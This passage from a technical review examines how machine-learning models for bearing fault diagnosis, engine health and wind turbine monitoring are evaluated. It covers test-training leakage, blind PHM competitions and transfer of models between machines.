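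On the Paderborn data, the network that used raw vibration was barely better than guessing on new bearings, but it scored 98.6% on repeat recordings of bearings it had been trained on. Both tests used the same network, so a lack of variety in training cannot explain the difference.

The Ottawa gap is smaller, probably for two reasons. Only the severe-fault recordings, about a third of that test, came from bearings that were in the training data. The University of Ottawa also recorded every bearing when healthy, with a weak fault and with a severe fault, so identifying a bearing does not reveal its condition in a given recording.

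The Case Western Reserve University result needs more caution. Each training set had three recordings, one for each fault type. The unfamiliar bearings also had faults of a different size, because every combination of fault type, size and position in that data set is a separate bearing. The fall from 100% to about 63% therefore combines the effects of a new bearing and a new fault size. The test included no healthy bearings, so it measured only how well the network told faults apart.

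Vieira and colleagues also examined what one of the Case Western networks had learned. The internal features that most influenced its decisions took similar values in all recordings of a given training bearing, whatever the load, but inconsistent values on other bearings with the same fault.

Leakage also hid differences between methods. On new Paderborn bearings, the envelope spectrum beat raw vibration by 23 percentage points, but on the unused parts of the training recordings, the two were less than two points apart.

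### Scores on new bearings, and the value of more bearings

In separate experiments, Vieira and colleagues tuned several models and tested them only on bearings absent from training, across 100 different splits. They added a fourth data set, from Hanoi University of Science and Technology, which they did not use in the fixed-model comparison. The last column shows how often the best model wrongly reports a fault when its threshold is low enough to catch 90% of the recordings with that fault.

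| Data set | Bearings used | Best model | Average score | False positives at 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 20 | Neural network | 93.1% | Inner ring 7%, outer ring 8%, ball 9%, cage 46% |
| Paderborn | 17 | Neural network | 79.6% | Inner ring 24%, outer ring 60% |
| Case Western | 20 | Random forest | 85.1% | Inner ring 27%, outer ring 42%, ball 35% |
| Hanoi | 33 | Random forest | 80.5% | Not given |

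The random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, used standard vibration measures that engineers had already worked out. It beat the neural network on two of the four data sets. Vieira and colleagues suspect that leakage explains part of deep learning's reputation in this field, because larger models are better at memorising.

An average score can hide a fault type that the model barely detects. The Ottawa model averages 93.1%, but to catch 90% of cage faults it would wrongly flag nearly half of the other recordings. Scores also depend heavily on which bearings are in the test set. On the Paderborn data, the standard deviation across splits was 13 percentage points, so a single split could have given almost any score from poor to excellent.

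Some published results contradict these low scores. The original Paderborn study reported 98.3% accuracy with different bearings for training and testing, and two later studies that apparently also used different bearings reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results, and the disagreement remains unexplained.

The researchers varied the number of bearings used in training to test whether more bearings help. More bearings usually means more recordings, so they kept the total number of training samples constant. The network went through 36 Ottawa recordings 600 times or 24 recordings 900 times, for 21,600 samples in both cases. Average scores rose with the number of distinct bearings on all four data sets. The Paderborn data had only 17 bearings, and recording each one 20 times under each of four conditions did not make up for that.

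This agrees with Le and Nguyen's decision to count each run to failure as one observation. It also means that each bearing used for training is one fewer for testing. With five bearings per fault type, training on four leaves only one to represent that fault in the test.

### What carries over to forecasting

These experiments test fault classification, whereas a normal behaviour model forecasts a reading, but the same mechanism applies when an engineer fits one model to several machines. Suppose turbine A's generator bearing runs 3 °C hotter than turbine B's under the same load, and A's gearbox oil also runs slightly warm. A flexible model can use the oil temperature to identify A and add 3 °C to the forecast. Testing on a random split of the data would give small errors, because both turbines appear in the training set. On turbine C, which has warm oil but an ordinary bearing, the forecast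 would be 3 °C too high and could hide a developing fault.

Random splits are riskier when a model predicts remaining useful life. Each engine fails at one particular cycle, so if the training and test sets both contain records from the same engine, a model that can identify the engine and its age can calculate the engine's remaining life from the failure cycle in the training data. The model would then score well by memorising that engine, as it can when each bearing has a single fault label.

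The size of the bearing results does not apply to turbine temperatures. A bearing's identity can completely determine its label, but a turbine's temperature also varies with load and weather, so identifying the turbine explains only the variation between machines. It is sometimes fine for a model to rely on traits specific to one machine. If an operator fits a model to one turbine and uses it only there, later data from that turbine are the right test, but a model meant for other turbines needs to be tested on turbines it was not fitted to.

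### A forecasting test on three simulated towers

Simulation allows a cleaner test, because every machine can face identical weather. *FLOATBench* (Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) simulated an existing reference tower for a 22-megawatt floating wind turbine and two stronger redesigns. Each tower went through the same 1,078 combinations of wind and waves, and each combination was run six times with different turbulence. The simulator calculated fatigue damage at 30 heights, and the researchers trained dozens of models to predict it from wind, waves and the tower's dimensions at each height.

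Their main measure divides the overall size of the errors by the overall size of the true values, so 0.05 is roughly a 5% error. When they trained and tested on random parts of one tower's data, the best models had errors of 0.02 to 0.04. They then trained on two towers and predicted the third.

| Training towers | Predicted tower | Error of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and first redesign | Second redesign | 0.067 |
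| Reference and second redesign | First redesign | 0.098 |
| Both redesigns | Reference | 0.423 |

Each redesign had a similar tower in the training data. Both are 12 metres wide at the base, with walls 124 and 118 millimetres thick. The reference tower is 10 metres wide with a 66-millimetre wall, so a model trained on the redesigns had to extrapolate well beyond their dimensions. The reference tower also naturally sways at 0.336 cycles per second, close to the rate at which the passing blades push on it (about 0.35), which may cause resonance. The redesigns sway at 0.573 and 0.537, so their data would have contained little of that effect, and the natural frequency was not among the model's inputs.

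The models underestimated the damage to the reference tower, which is the dangerous kind of error. The simulator calculated that the tower would use up its fatigue life in about nine months, compared with a planned 25 years.

The three transfers had an average error of 0.196, but none had an error close to that. An operator who had tested only the two redesigns would have expected an error below 0.1 on the third transfer, but the actual error was more than four times as large. With only two tested towers, the rank argument gives at best a probability of 2/3 that a third does no worse than the worse of the two. Even this assumes that the towers are drawn at random from one population, which isn't true of a new design.

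### Between and beyond the training conditions

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested how well models predict in new weather on a tower used in training. They trained on 18 of 22 wind speeds, leaving out two in the middle of the range to test interpolation and one at each end to test extrapolation. The two outer speeds were only 1 m/s beyond the training range, yet average relative errors in the extrapolated wind conditions were 6 to 20 times those in conditions used in training. Extrapolating to new wave conditions increased errors by only 10% to 40%.

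The models also ranked differently on points outside the training range in both wind and waves. The best model overall ranked 23rd on those points for the reference tower and 11th for each redesign. The model that did best on them ranked between 69th and 79th overall. A random split could not have shown this, because it leaves almost no test points outside the training range.

Results on real vibration data are more mixed. In *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a large diagnosis model around a language model and trained it on ten public bearing data sets. When samples from all ten were split at random into training and test sets, the model identified the bearing's condition correctly in 99.40% of test samples. When the researchers left one speed and load at a time out of training,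 accuracy exceeded 80% in 17 of 26 tests and fell as low as 54%.

Zou and colleagues conclude that the model works at conditions between those it was trained on and does worse outside that range. Several results are consistent with this. On one data set with three speeds, accuracy was 87% and 82% at the lower two speeds and 67% at the highest. On the Paderborn data, it was 65% in the only low-speed condition and at least 89% in the other two. Eight older methods scored between 26% and 39% in that low-speed condition.

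Staying within the range of training conditions makes success more likely, but other results show that it is not a sufficient check. On a data set abbreviated HUST, unrelated to the Hanoi data set, accuracy was 88% at the lowest speed, 20 revolutions per second, but 57% at 40 and 63% at 65. The paper describes 65 as the highest speed, although its summary of the data lists speeds up to 80. On another data set, accuracy was 54% at the middle condition and 76% and 97% at the outer two.

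These tests also use the same bearings for training and testing wherever a bearing ran under several conditions, as in the Paderborn data, because they split the data by condition. The fixed-model experiment showed that such splits can inflate scores. When Zou and colleagues left out whole data sets, and therefore whole test rigs, accuracy fell to between 20% and 63%. Guessing among the five possible answers would give about 20%. When the models only had to separate healthy from faulty, they were right 63% to 91% of the time. Those figures are hard to judge without knowing the share of faulty samples, since a model that always predicts "faulty" is right 80% of the time if 80% of the samples are faulty.

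Fine-tuning on a few labelled samples from the new rig, up to five per fault type at each of up to three conditions, raised accuracy to between 57% and 100%. On one data set it rose from 20% to 96%. But the researchers drew these samples from the same data set they tested on and did not report using different bearings for fine-tuning and testing, so the model may partly have learned to recognise individual bearings. The method also needs labelled examples of each fault on the new machine, which few operators have.

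### How common leaking tests are

Vieira and colleagues cite earlier reviews of work published between 2008 and 2020, in which 40 of 41 studies on the Case Western data used designs open to leakage. Leakage is hard to avoid with that data set because it contains only two healthy bearings.

Wheat and colleagues (2024) examined 55 papers that used the Paderborn data and found that only six dealt with the problem properly. They judged ten others likely to be affected. The remaining 39 are in neither group, so their scores may not be inflated. In *Test-Training Leakage in Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Condition-Based Maintenance*, Matania, Cohen and colleagues (2024) called incorrect separation of training and test data a fairly widespread problem in vibration-based fault classification.

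The warnings had little visible effect on the 2025 papers that Vieira and colleagues checked. Of 18 papers, eight used random splits, nine used condition-wise splits and one did not explain its split. None described a bearing-wise split, and 17 reported results of 97% or higher. The sample is small, and only ten of the papers were chosen at random, all ten from one journal. The researchers also chose papers in which models were trained and tested within one data set, so the count does not cover studies that test across rigs.

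*Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis* (Jachymczyk and Lalik) offers a standard set of six transfer tests on the Case Western and Paderborn data. Each recording goes entirely into either the training data or the test data, which prevents leakage between segments of the same recording. Some of the transfers were nearly solved and others were much harder, and the results for neural networks could depend on the random values at the start of training. Different recordings can still come from the same bearing, so a near-perfect score still needs a check of which bearings the training data contained.

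Researchers often propose adding physical knowledge to a model to make it work in new situations. For example, they can require that predicted wear never decreases, or add simulated faults to the training data. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviewed 212 studies of such models. Many reported better accuracy, but most evidence of generalisation came from conditions within the range of the training data. The review found that the harder case of new conditions, environments or machines was "almost never targeted directly". It adds that where simulated data widened the training range, an improvement may simply reflect the extra data.

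### What rigs and simulators cannot show

Rig experiments can isolate a cause, as the fixed-model experiment does, but they cannot measure how often that cause matters in a fleet. Faults are also far more common in rig data than in service. Suppose 5 of 1,000 bearings have an inner-ring fault, and a model classifies each bearing once with the Ottawa rates of 90% detection and 6.5% false positives. It would find four or five of the damaged bearings and wrongly flag about 65 others, so only about one flagged bearing in 15 would have the fault. This proportion cannot be calculated from the laboratory score alone, because that score does not depend on how common the fault is.

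Faults made in a workshop also differ from natural wear. The Case Western researchers used electrical discharges to cut small pits into the metal, and the Hanoi faults were artificial too. The Paderborn researchers found that models trained on artificial damage did poorly on bearings worn out in accelerated life tests. Even those tests compress years of wear into a much shorter time. The recordings from Ottawa, Case Western and Hanoi last about ten seconds each, too short to include a change of season, a drifting sensor or an oil change.

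A new bearing on the same rig is also a smaller change than a new machine, because the motor, housing and sensor stay the same. Vieira and colleagues therefore recommend that models meant for new machines be tested on machines that supplied none of the training data. Scores from tests that only separate the data by bearing, such as the 93.1% at Ottawa, are likely to overstate how well a model would work on a new machine.

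A different limitation of simulators is that their machines differ only in ways somebody has programmed. The three FLOATBench towers share a floating platform, a mooring system and a controller, and the wind and waves always come from the same direction. Two simulated copies of one tower would respond identically to the same weather, but two real turbines of the same model can have bearing temperatures that differ by a degree or two for no recorded reason. A simulation can include such differences only if someone has already measured their size in a real fleet.

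Neither kind of experiment uses a random sample of the machines an operator owns, so its results cannot provide the failure rates expected from the rank argument. A competition on helicopter engines that the entrants had never seen comes closer to providing them, as do power forecasts tested on one turbine at a time, with that turbine left out of the fitting. Information on the cost of errors is also missing. Braun and colleagues found that none of the 212 studies linked improved accuracy to better maintenance decisions or lower costs.

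## Blind tests on machines the modellers never saw

Researchers who test their own model usually have the correct answers for the test machines. Even if they never train on those answers, they can try many versions of the model and publish the best score. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and chance moves each score independently with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Researchers can also choose which machine to hold out, or discard a recording after seeing that the model fails on it.

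In a blind test, someone other than the modellers holds the target unit's outcomes. The modellers receive the unit's sensor readings, submit forecasts and get a score. They cannot train on the target's outcomes, which rules out leakage from a random split, and all entrants are tested on the same machines. Repeated submissions weaken this protection because each score gives entrants some information about the hidden outcomes.

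The Prognostics and Health Management (PHM) Society, a professional body for machine monitoring, ran competitions of this kind on engines in 2024 and 2025. In both, entrants received daily scores on a test set, while the ranking depended on other data, called the final set here. (The organisers called it the validation set.)

### Seven helicopter engines

The 2024 task was to judge the health of helicopter turbine engines from ordinary flight measurements. In *Assessing Helicopter Turbine Engine Health*, Han, Liang and colleagues describe data from seven engines of the same make and model. Four engines supplied 742,624 labelled readings for training. The organisers shuffled these readings and removed the engine identities. The other three engines supplied the test set and the final set, with 21,436 readings each.

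Every reading included the outside temperature, altitude, airspeed, gas temperature, two measures of engine output and speed, and the torque the engine delivered. Entrants had to estimate the torque margin, which is

100 × (measured torque − target torque) / target torque.

The target torque is the torque the engine is designed to deliver under those conditions, and entrants did not receive it for the hidden engines. A margin of −5 means the engine delivers 5% less torque than its target. Entrants also had to classify each reading as healthy or faulty and state their confidence.

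The overall score was the average of a torque score and a fault score. For torque, entrants submitted a probability distribution and were scored on its height at the true value, scaled to a maximum of 1. Han and colleagues noticed that a flat distribution one percentage point wide has a height of exactly 1, so centring one on any estimate within half a point of the true value earned full marks. Entrants therefore had little reason to report their real uncertainty.

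Han and colleagues also wrote the fault score as a formula so that they could train on it. If p is the stated probability of a fault, a healthy reading scores 1 − 2p and a faulty one scores p − (1 − p) − 4(1 − p)¹¹. A fully confident answer scores 1 if it is correct, −1 if it is a false alarm, and −5 if it misses a fault. A missed fault with p = 0.3 scores about −0.5, so the heavy penalty applies only to entrants who were nearly certain that a faulty engine was healthy.

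The winner scored 0.997, the runner-up 0.941, the third team 0.918 and the tenth 0.788. An entrant who estimated torque perfectly but gave every reading a 50% chance of being faulty would have scored about 0.5.

Most teams did worse on the final set than on the test set. In October 2025, the leaderboards in the PHM Society's *PHM 2024 Data Challenge Submission Area* listed 32 teams with scores on both, and 27 of them scored lower on the final set. Some of these entries were submitted after the competition ended. The final set may have been harder, or teams may have tuned their models to the daily scores.

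### Where flexibility helped and where it hurt

Han and colleagues, the runners-up, predicted the target torque with a third-order polynomial, which includes squares, cubes and products of the inputs, and calculated the torque margin from that prediction. They then used logistic regression to classify faults from the estimated margin and the sensor readings. They compared this model with versions that differed in one part.

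| Version | Training score | Test score (hidden engines) |
|---|---|---|
| Final model | 0.933 | 0.984 |
| Linear torque model | 0.808 | 0.857 |
| Second-order fault classifier | 0.946 | 0.938 |
| Third-order fault classifier | 0.976 | 0.936 |
| Fault classifier trained without the competition's penalty | 0.933 | 0.975 |

A more flexible torque model did better on both the training engines and the hidden ones, but a more flexible fault classifier did better on the training engines and worse on the hidden ones.

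This is probably because target torque is a design figure. The same conditions imply the same target on every engine of that model, so a curve fitted to four engines also holds for a fifth. The boundary between healthy and faulty readings, however, had to be learned from very few examples. Ozeki, Masuzaki and colleagues, in *Estimating the health of turbine engine*, inferred from the continuity of temperature and altitude that all the faulty training readings came from just two engines. A flexible classifier could have learned the peculiarities of those two engines.

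Han and colleagues saw the same pattern in larger models. Boosted trees, random forests and a neural network all scored perfectly in training but did less well on the hidden engines, where the neural network was much better than the tree-based models. The team could not have found this out from the training data, because the eng
ine identities had been removed and any split of the readings would have put the same engines on both sides.

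In *Robust Health Condition Prediction of Helicopter Turboshaft Engines*, Wu, Wang and Li held out the 24,160 training readings that most resembled the unlabelled ones and classified 99.5% of them correctly. The held-out readings came from the same four engines as the rest, and they warned that the model might still perform poorly if the hidden engines operated differently. They also found that training on the roughly 190,000 most similar readings worked better than using more of the data. Romano, Siegel and colleagues (2024), who used neural networks for both tasks, came eighth in the final ranking with a score of 0.849.

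Han and colleagues' comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. The third-order classifier lowered the test score by 0.048, but the chosen model's score also fell by 0.043, from 0.984 on the test set to 0.941 on the final set. Han and colleagues knew the test scores while they were developing the model, so the final score is a better estimate of how it would do on a new engine.

### A rule based on thin air

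Ozeki and colleagues, a team from Mitsubishi Electric, won by adding a quantity that was not in the data. Density altitude is altitude corrected for temperature. Hot air is thinner, so on a hot day an engine performs as if it were flying higher. They calculated it as

1.2376 × pressure altitude + 118.8 × outside temperature − 1782.

They reasoned that a faulty engine has a low torque margin, but a healthy one also loses margin in thin air, so a low margin is stronger evidence of a fault at low density altitude. They drew a line at a margin of 2.5 − 0.01 × density altitude. Below a density altitude of 500, they labelled any reading under the line as faulty. At 500 or above, they labelled any reading on or over the line as healthy. At a density altitude of 1,000, for example, an engine delivering 7% less torque than its target would still count as healthy. Readings that neither rule covered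 kept the label from a boosted-tree model.

On the test set, boosted trees using only the supplied measurements scored 0.797. Adding density altitude and the estimated torque margin as inputs raised the score to 0.864. Smoothing over similar readings made almost no difference, and the two rules raised the score to 0.902. Until then, the team had stated a confidence of only 0.7 for healthy readings, in case it was missing faults. Raising that confidence to 1.0 without changing the method brought the score to 0.999, so much of the remaining gap had come from the low stated confidence rather than wrong labels.

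The same procedure scored above 0.99 on the final set, but the team had plotted the hidden engines' unlabelled readings before settling on the rules. A high daily score also helped convince them that the pattern held for those engines. In the training data, it held for only one of the two engines they identified. The rules suited the three hidden engines, but a fourth might have resembled the training engine that didn't follow the pattern. An operator can check whether a new engine's readings follow the pattern only after it has flown for a while.

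### Jet engines with two sensors missing

The PHM Society's *PHM North America 2025 Conference Data Challenge* asked entrants to estimate how many flights remained before a jet engine's next compressor wash, compressor overhaul and turbine overhaul. The score was a weighted squared error, with zero as a perfect result. Late predictions counted twice as much as early ones, and errors counted more when the event was near.

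*Maintenance Service Events Prediction Modeling of Aircraft Gas Turbine Engines* (Pankaj, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the data, which came from a simulator. The training set and the two hidden sets, test and final, each had four engines. Two engines in each hidden set flew over a wider range of speeds and altitudes than any training engine, and they wore out faster. The hidden engines also lacked two sensors available in training, which measured the pressure entering the high-pressure compressor and the temperature leaving the turbine.

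Pankaj and colleagues at the software company MathWorks replaced the missing sensors with virtual ones. They fitted a regression on the training engines to predict each missing reading from the remaining sensors, then used the predictions as if they were measurements. This lets a model run without one of its inputs, but it adds no information about the target engine. It also assumes that the sensors are related in the same way on the training and target engines. The team checked the regression on a random fifth of the training data, which could not show whether it stayed accurate on engines flown outside the training range.

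The organisers had split each hidden engine's record into files and shuffled them. Pankaj and colleagues put the files back in order by matching the estimated wear at the end of one file to the start of the next, and they credit this as a key factor in their top test ranking. They had also noticed that every training engine stopped at exactly 20,000 flights, so they adjusted their last predictions for each engine by hand. An operator forecasting for an engine in service would have neither the later files nor a fixed stopping point.

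The PHM Society's *PHM 2025 Data Challenge Ongoing Leader Board* shows how little the test scores indicated about the final ones.

| Team | Test score | Test rank | Final score | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathWorks | 0.35 | 1 | 97.7 | 12 |
| WISDOM | 1.8 | 2 | 96.5 | 11 |
| ICDI | 13.6 | 3 | 104.1 | 13 |
| PHHQ | 21.2 | 4 | 128.7 | 16 |
| aeae | 23.2 | 5 | 89.0 | 10 |
| lookhill | 36.3 | 6 | 48.6 | 2 |
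| SAM-IPA-1 | 37.1 | 7 | 47.5 | 1 |

Accounts of who won differ. Pankaj (2025), in *Winning a Predictive Maintenance Data Challenge with Engineering Expertise*, writes that MathWorks took first place, while Sun Yat-sen University, in *SYSU team wins global championship at 2025 PHM Data Challenge* (2025), names its own team, SAM-IPA-1. The organisers had said they would judge the winners on the final set, where SAM-IPA-1 came first. In its conference paper, the MathWorks team claims first place only in the test phase.

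Han and Liang (2025), in *Estimating Cycles to Maintenance Events For Jet Engines Using Engine-specific Measurement Residual*, describe the method of team PHHQ, which fitted a separate linear model to each engine and treated whatever the model didn't explain as wear. They suspect that the two hidden groups of engines differed substantially. But both groups had two engines flown within the training range and two beyond it. Teams could replace their test submission as often as they liked and see a new score each day, but the organisers scored the final set only once. Tuning to the test set is therefore at least as plausible an explanation for the difference between the test and final scores.

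Chance also played a part. Han and Liang count only 47 samples, so one bad estimate can dominate the score. If the largest true value was 12,500 flights, predicting a compressor overhaul in 5,500 flights when it was due in 500 would add about 9.5 points to the overall score, compared with a gap of 1.0 between first and second place.

### A sealed test between two milling machines

Researchers can make their own tests stricter by fixing every choice before they run the model on the target. Bouaziz, Ostertag and Demasles did this in *World Models for Cross-Machine CNC Transfer under Partial Sensor Overlap* (September 2026), using separate public data sets from two computer-controlled milling machines. The source machine had 17 usable sensor signals, and the target machine had 10 of these, which measured current, torque and power. The source data covered about eight hours of operation and the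 target data about 50 minutes.

The model read 32 seconds of sensor data, together with past and planned commands for spindle speed and feed rate, and forecast the sensors up to 16 seconds ahead. Each signal came with a marker showing whether the machine measured it. The network left unmeasured signals out of its calculations instead of filling them in, so it treated a missing sensor differently from one that read zero. Bouaziz and colleagues hid source sensors at random during training to teach the network to work with incomplete sets. In the most reduced version of the data, each sensor was absent about 45% of the time, close to the 41% of sensors that the target lacked.

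Sensors with the same name in the two data sets sometimes used different units. One data set recorded power in watts and the other in kilowatts. Feed rates were in millimetres per second on one machine and millimetres per minute on the other, and spindle speeds were in degrees per second on one and revolutions per minute on the other. Bouaziz and colleagues found and corrected all three mismatches before training, which would otherwise have caused errors by factors of 1,000, 60 and 6 respectively.

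They listed 20 designs in advance and ranked them on source data alone. One design led after four training runs of each, with different random starting values (seeds), but another led after further runs. They froze the new leader and evaluated it on the target once. They enforced the blinding themselves, and it was incomplete because they had already run an earlier version of the model on the target. They report that those earlier results did not affect the choice.

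Errors are in units of each signal's standard deviation on the source machine, so 0.5 means half the usual variation there.

| Method | Error on the target machine |
|---|---|
| Repeating the last value | 0.654 |
| Frozen model | 0.546 |
| PatchTST, a standard forecaster | 0.503 |
| iTransformer, a standard forecaster | 0.498 |
| Same design with per-window normalisation, added later | 0.495 |

The frozen model beat the simplest forecast, but it explained only about 1% of the variation in the target's signals. At 8 and 16 seconds ahead, it did worse than always forecasting the target's average would have, although nobody would know that average in advance. On the source machine, the frozen model and the two standard forecasters had similar errors, between 0.80 and 0.82, so the source results did not indicate the gap on the target.

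### Normalising each window

The frozen model scaled each signal by subtracting its average on the source machine and dividing by its standard deviation there. The two standard forecasters instead used per-window normalisation, which takes the average and standard deviation from the most recent readings of the machine being forecast.

Suppose a motor on the source machine draws 10 amperes on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The target's motor draws about 16 amperes for the same work and varies by 1. With fixed scaling, an ordinary target reading of 16 becomes (16 − 10)/2 = 3, a value the model rarely met in training. Per-window normalisation works in four steps:

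1. Calculate the average and standard deviation of the last 32 readings, here 16 and 1.
2. Subtract the average from each reading and divide by the standard deviation, so that 16 becomes 0 and 17 becomes 1.
3. Let the model forecast on this scale. It might predict 0.5.
4. Reverse the scaling, which gives 16 + 0.5 × 1 = 16.5 amperes.

The second step removes any constant difference in level between the two machines and the fourth restores it, so the model does not need to account for it. The method requires no labelled data or retraining on the target machine.

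Bouaziz and colleagues added this step to their own design and retrained it with three seeds. The average error on the target fell from 0.555 to 0.495, matching the standard forecasters. Most of the gain came from signals whose level differed greatly between the machines. The error for vertical-axis current fell from 0.84 to 0.20, while errors for spindle current and spindle torque rose slightly.

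The model also predicts a standard deviation for each forecast value, as a measure of uncertainty, and per-window normalisation made these estimates much less reliable. When the spindle stands still for 32 seconds, its readings barely change, and the window's standard deviation falls to a preset minimum of about 0.003. The fourth step multiplies the forecast uncertainty by that number, which leaves a very narrow predicted range around the idle readings. If the spindle starts within the next 16 seconds, the actual reading lies far outside that range.

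Negative log-likelihood measures how improbable the actual readings were under the forecast, so lower is better. For a normal distribution, its main term is the squared error divided by twice the squared standard deviation. A forecast with a standard deviation of 0.02 that misses by 0.5 is off by 25 standard deviations and scores about 310. On the target machine, the average score rose from 0.52 for the frozen model to 20.6 with per-window normalisation. The original design averaged 0.89 over the same three seeds, so the choice of seed does not explain the rise.

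After the change, ranges meant to contain 90% of readings contained 87.4% of them, compared with 95.3% before. Most of the ranges were still reasonable, but a minority of extreme misses raised the average. A monitoring system that set its alarm threshold from the forecast standard deviation would probably raise false alarms when idle machines started. On the source machine, the same change had brought coverage closer to 90%, so it would have looked like an improvement in both accuracy and uncertainty to anyone testing only on source data. Bouaziz and colleagues suggest setting a higher minimum for the window's standard deviation, or forecasting the uncertainty on the fixed scale, but have not tested either.

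Per-window normalisation, like other methods that keep adapting to recent readings, can hide a developing fault, so it is better suited to short-term forecasting than to detecting slow damage.

The evidence comes from one pair of machines and seven production runs on the target. The 0.546 came from a single seed, and two other seeds of the same design gave 0.547 and 0.572. Bouaziz and colleagues trained each standard forecaster only once, so the differences among 0.495, 0.498 and 0.503 are too small to rank the three. It is also unclear whether the model used the planned commands on the target, because shuffling the commands given to the earlier version changed its error there by less than 0.005.

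## Fault detection moved between wind turbines

Wind farms keep years of SCADA data, so researchers can test a transfer on existing records. They choose a source turbine and a target turbine, give the model only a few weeks or months of the target's history, and run it on later data as if the readings were arriving live. They can also fit an ordinary model to a year or more of the target's own data for comparison.

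These replays include the real weather, wear and sensor problems that laboratory rigs lack. But few turbines in the records had a confirmed fault, so each team had to find another way to decide which readings counted as faulty. The teams' scores are therefore not comparable.

### Correcting a temperature forecast

In 2021, Zgraggen, Ulmer and colleagues moved a forecasting model between wind turbines (*Transfer Learning Approaches for Wind Turbine Fault Detection using Deep Learning*). The model, a convolutional neural network, looked for patterns in a stretch of recent readings and predicted gearbox-bearing temperature from power, wind speed, rotor speed and outside temperature. They fitted it to a year of healthy data from the source turbine, about 40,000 readings, and adapted it to the target turbine in three ways.

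The simplest method leaves the network unchanged and adds a linear regression fitted to target data. The regression takes the network's forecast for the target turbine and the four current inputs, and produces a corrected forecast. If the target's bearing runs 3 °C hotter at every load, the regression adds 3 °C. It can also correct a difference that grows steadily with power, which subtracting a single average cannot do.

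Another method keeps the regression and trains a second network on target data to predict the remaining error. This network takes recent history as well as current inputs, so it can learn, for example, that the target's bearing warms up more slowly. The last method fine-tunes the whole original network at a fifth of its original learning rate.

Zgraggen and colleagues had almost no fault records to score these methods against, so they fitted the same kind of network to a full year of the target turbine's own data. They labelled a reading "faulty" if its residual from this model was higher than 95% of the residuals expected from a healthy turbine. They then calculated average precision, the share of flagged readings labelled "faulty", averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. A perfect score is 1.

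The transfer within one farm used a full year of target data for the adaptation. Fine-tuning scored 0.76 and the regression 0.74. Fine-tuning took about 40% less time than training a new network, and the regression took almost no time. When the regression was applied to five target turbines on the farm, the plotted residuals looked much like those of each turbine's own model. These results support the regression as a quick way to set up models for a large farm, but they do not cover new turbines, which would not have a year of data.

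Four of the same researchers had introduced the regression a year earlier in *Cross-Turbine Training of Convolutional Neural Networks for SCADA-Based Fault Detection*. They reported that it detected one type of sudden fault and one type of slowly developing fault about as accurately as a model trained on the target turbine.

### Three winter months on a new farm

The harder test used a source turbine from another farm and only three months of winter data from the target. The last column below gives the change in the average residual between that winter and a healthy summer period, with the standard deviation across eight training runs. The unit is presumably °C.

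| Method | Target data | Average precision | Winter-to-summer change in average residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own model | 12 months | 0.79 | 0.20 ± 0.03 |
| Target's own model | 3 months | 0.66 | 1.46 ± 0.38 |
| Regression | 3 months | 0.67 | −0.10 ± 0.11 |
| Regression and second network | 3 months | 0.76 | 0.22 ± 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning | 3 months | 0.75 | −0.24 ± 0.18 |

The model fitted only to the target's winter data failed in summer because the bearing's temperature depends differently on wind and outside temperature in the two seasons. If the model's winter residuals had a standard deviation of 1 °C, a threshold that 1% of them exceeded would be about 2.3 °C. In summer, the average residual rose by 1.46 °C and the standard deviation by 0.65 °C, so about 30% of healthy readings would exceed that threshold.

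The regression almost removed this seasonal error, because the source network had been trained on a full year of data. But its residuals were more scattered than those of the full-year model, and the scatter determines the threshold. Doubling the scatter moves the threshold twice as far from zero, so a fault must heat the bearing twice as much to reach it. Zgraggen and colleagues found that the regression missed many of the readings labelled faulty. The second network reduced the scatter and brought the score close to that of the full-year model.

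Fine-tuning did almost as well, and a gap of 0.01 on one pair of turbines does not show which method is better. Zgraggen and colleagues prefer the second network mainly because fine-tuning varied more between training runs. They also warn that if the learning rate is too high, fine-tuning erases what the network learned from the source, leaving it close to a model trained on the winter data alone.

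Even the full-year model scored only 0.79 against labels from the same kind of model. It would have scored 1 against labels from its own residuals, so the labels probably came from a different training run, or the researchers processed the residuals differently. Either way, part of the gap between 0.76 and 1 comes from noise in the labels.

No method can use winter data to learn how a mechanism that runs only in summer behaves. If the target turbine has a cooling system that starts only in hot weather, the correction for it has to come from the source turbine, and it will be wrong if the source has a different cooling system.

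### Threshold, decoder or whole network

*Transfer learning applications for autoencoder-based anomaly detection in wind turbines* (Roelofs, Gück and Faulstich, 2024) compares recalibration with fine-tuning on two wind farms in the German North Sea, using ten turbines from farm A and six of another type from farm B. It is the journal version of *Transfer learning applications for anomaly detection in wind turbines* and gives fuller results.

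In one study, researchers moved an autoencoder trained on a year of one turbine's data to other turbines on the same farm. They then reset only the threshold, reset the threshold and retrained the decoder, or retrained the whole network. They tested each version on data from the month after the tuning period, alongside a model trained on a full year of the target turbine's own data.

The comparison used a score that combines precision (the share of flagged readings that were labelled anomalous) and recall (the share of labelled anomalies that the model flagged). The score gives precision more weight because operators especially want to avoid false alarms. The table shows the average change in score from the target turbine's own model, with three months of tuning data.

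| Farm | Source of the model | Threshold only | Decoder | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Turbine 1 | +0.068 | +0.093 | +0.088 |
| A | Turbine 40 | +0.008 | +0.098 | +0.100 |
| A | The nine other turbines | −0.093 | −0.084 | −0.064 |
| B | Turbine 42 | +0.008 | +0.025 | +0.030 |
| B | Turbine 70 | +0.016 | +0.034 | +0.024 |
| B | The five other turbines | −0.037 | −0.023 | −0.020 |

When the source was a single turbine, the transferred model matched the target's own model after only a threshold reset. Fine-tuning improved the score further, and one month of target data worked about as well as three. But on farm A the gain came entirely from precision, as the transferred models raised fewer false alarms but missed more anomalies. Recall fell by 8 to 9 percentage points when only the threshold was reset, and by 2 to 4 points with fine-tuning.

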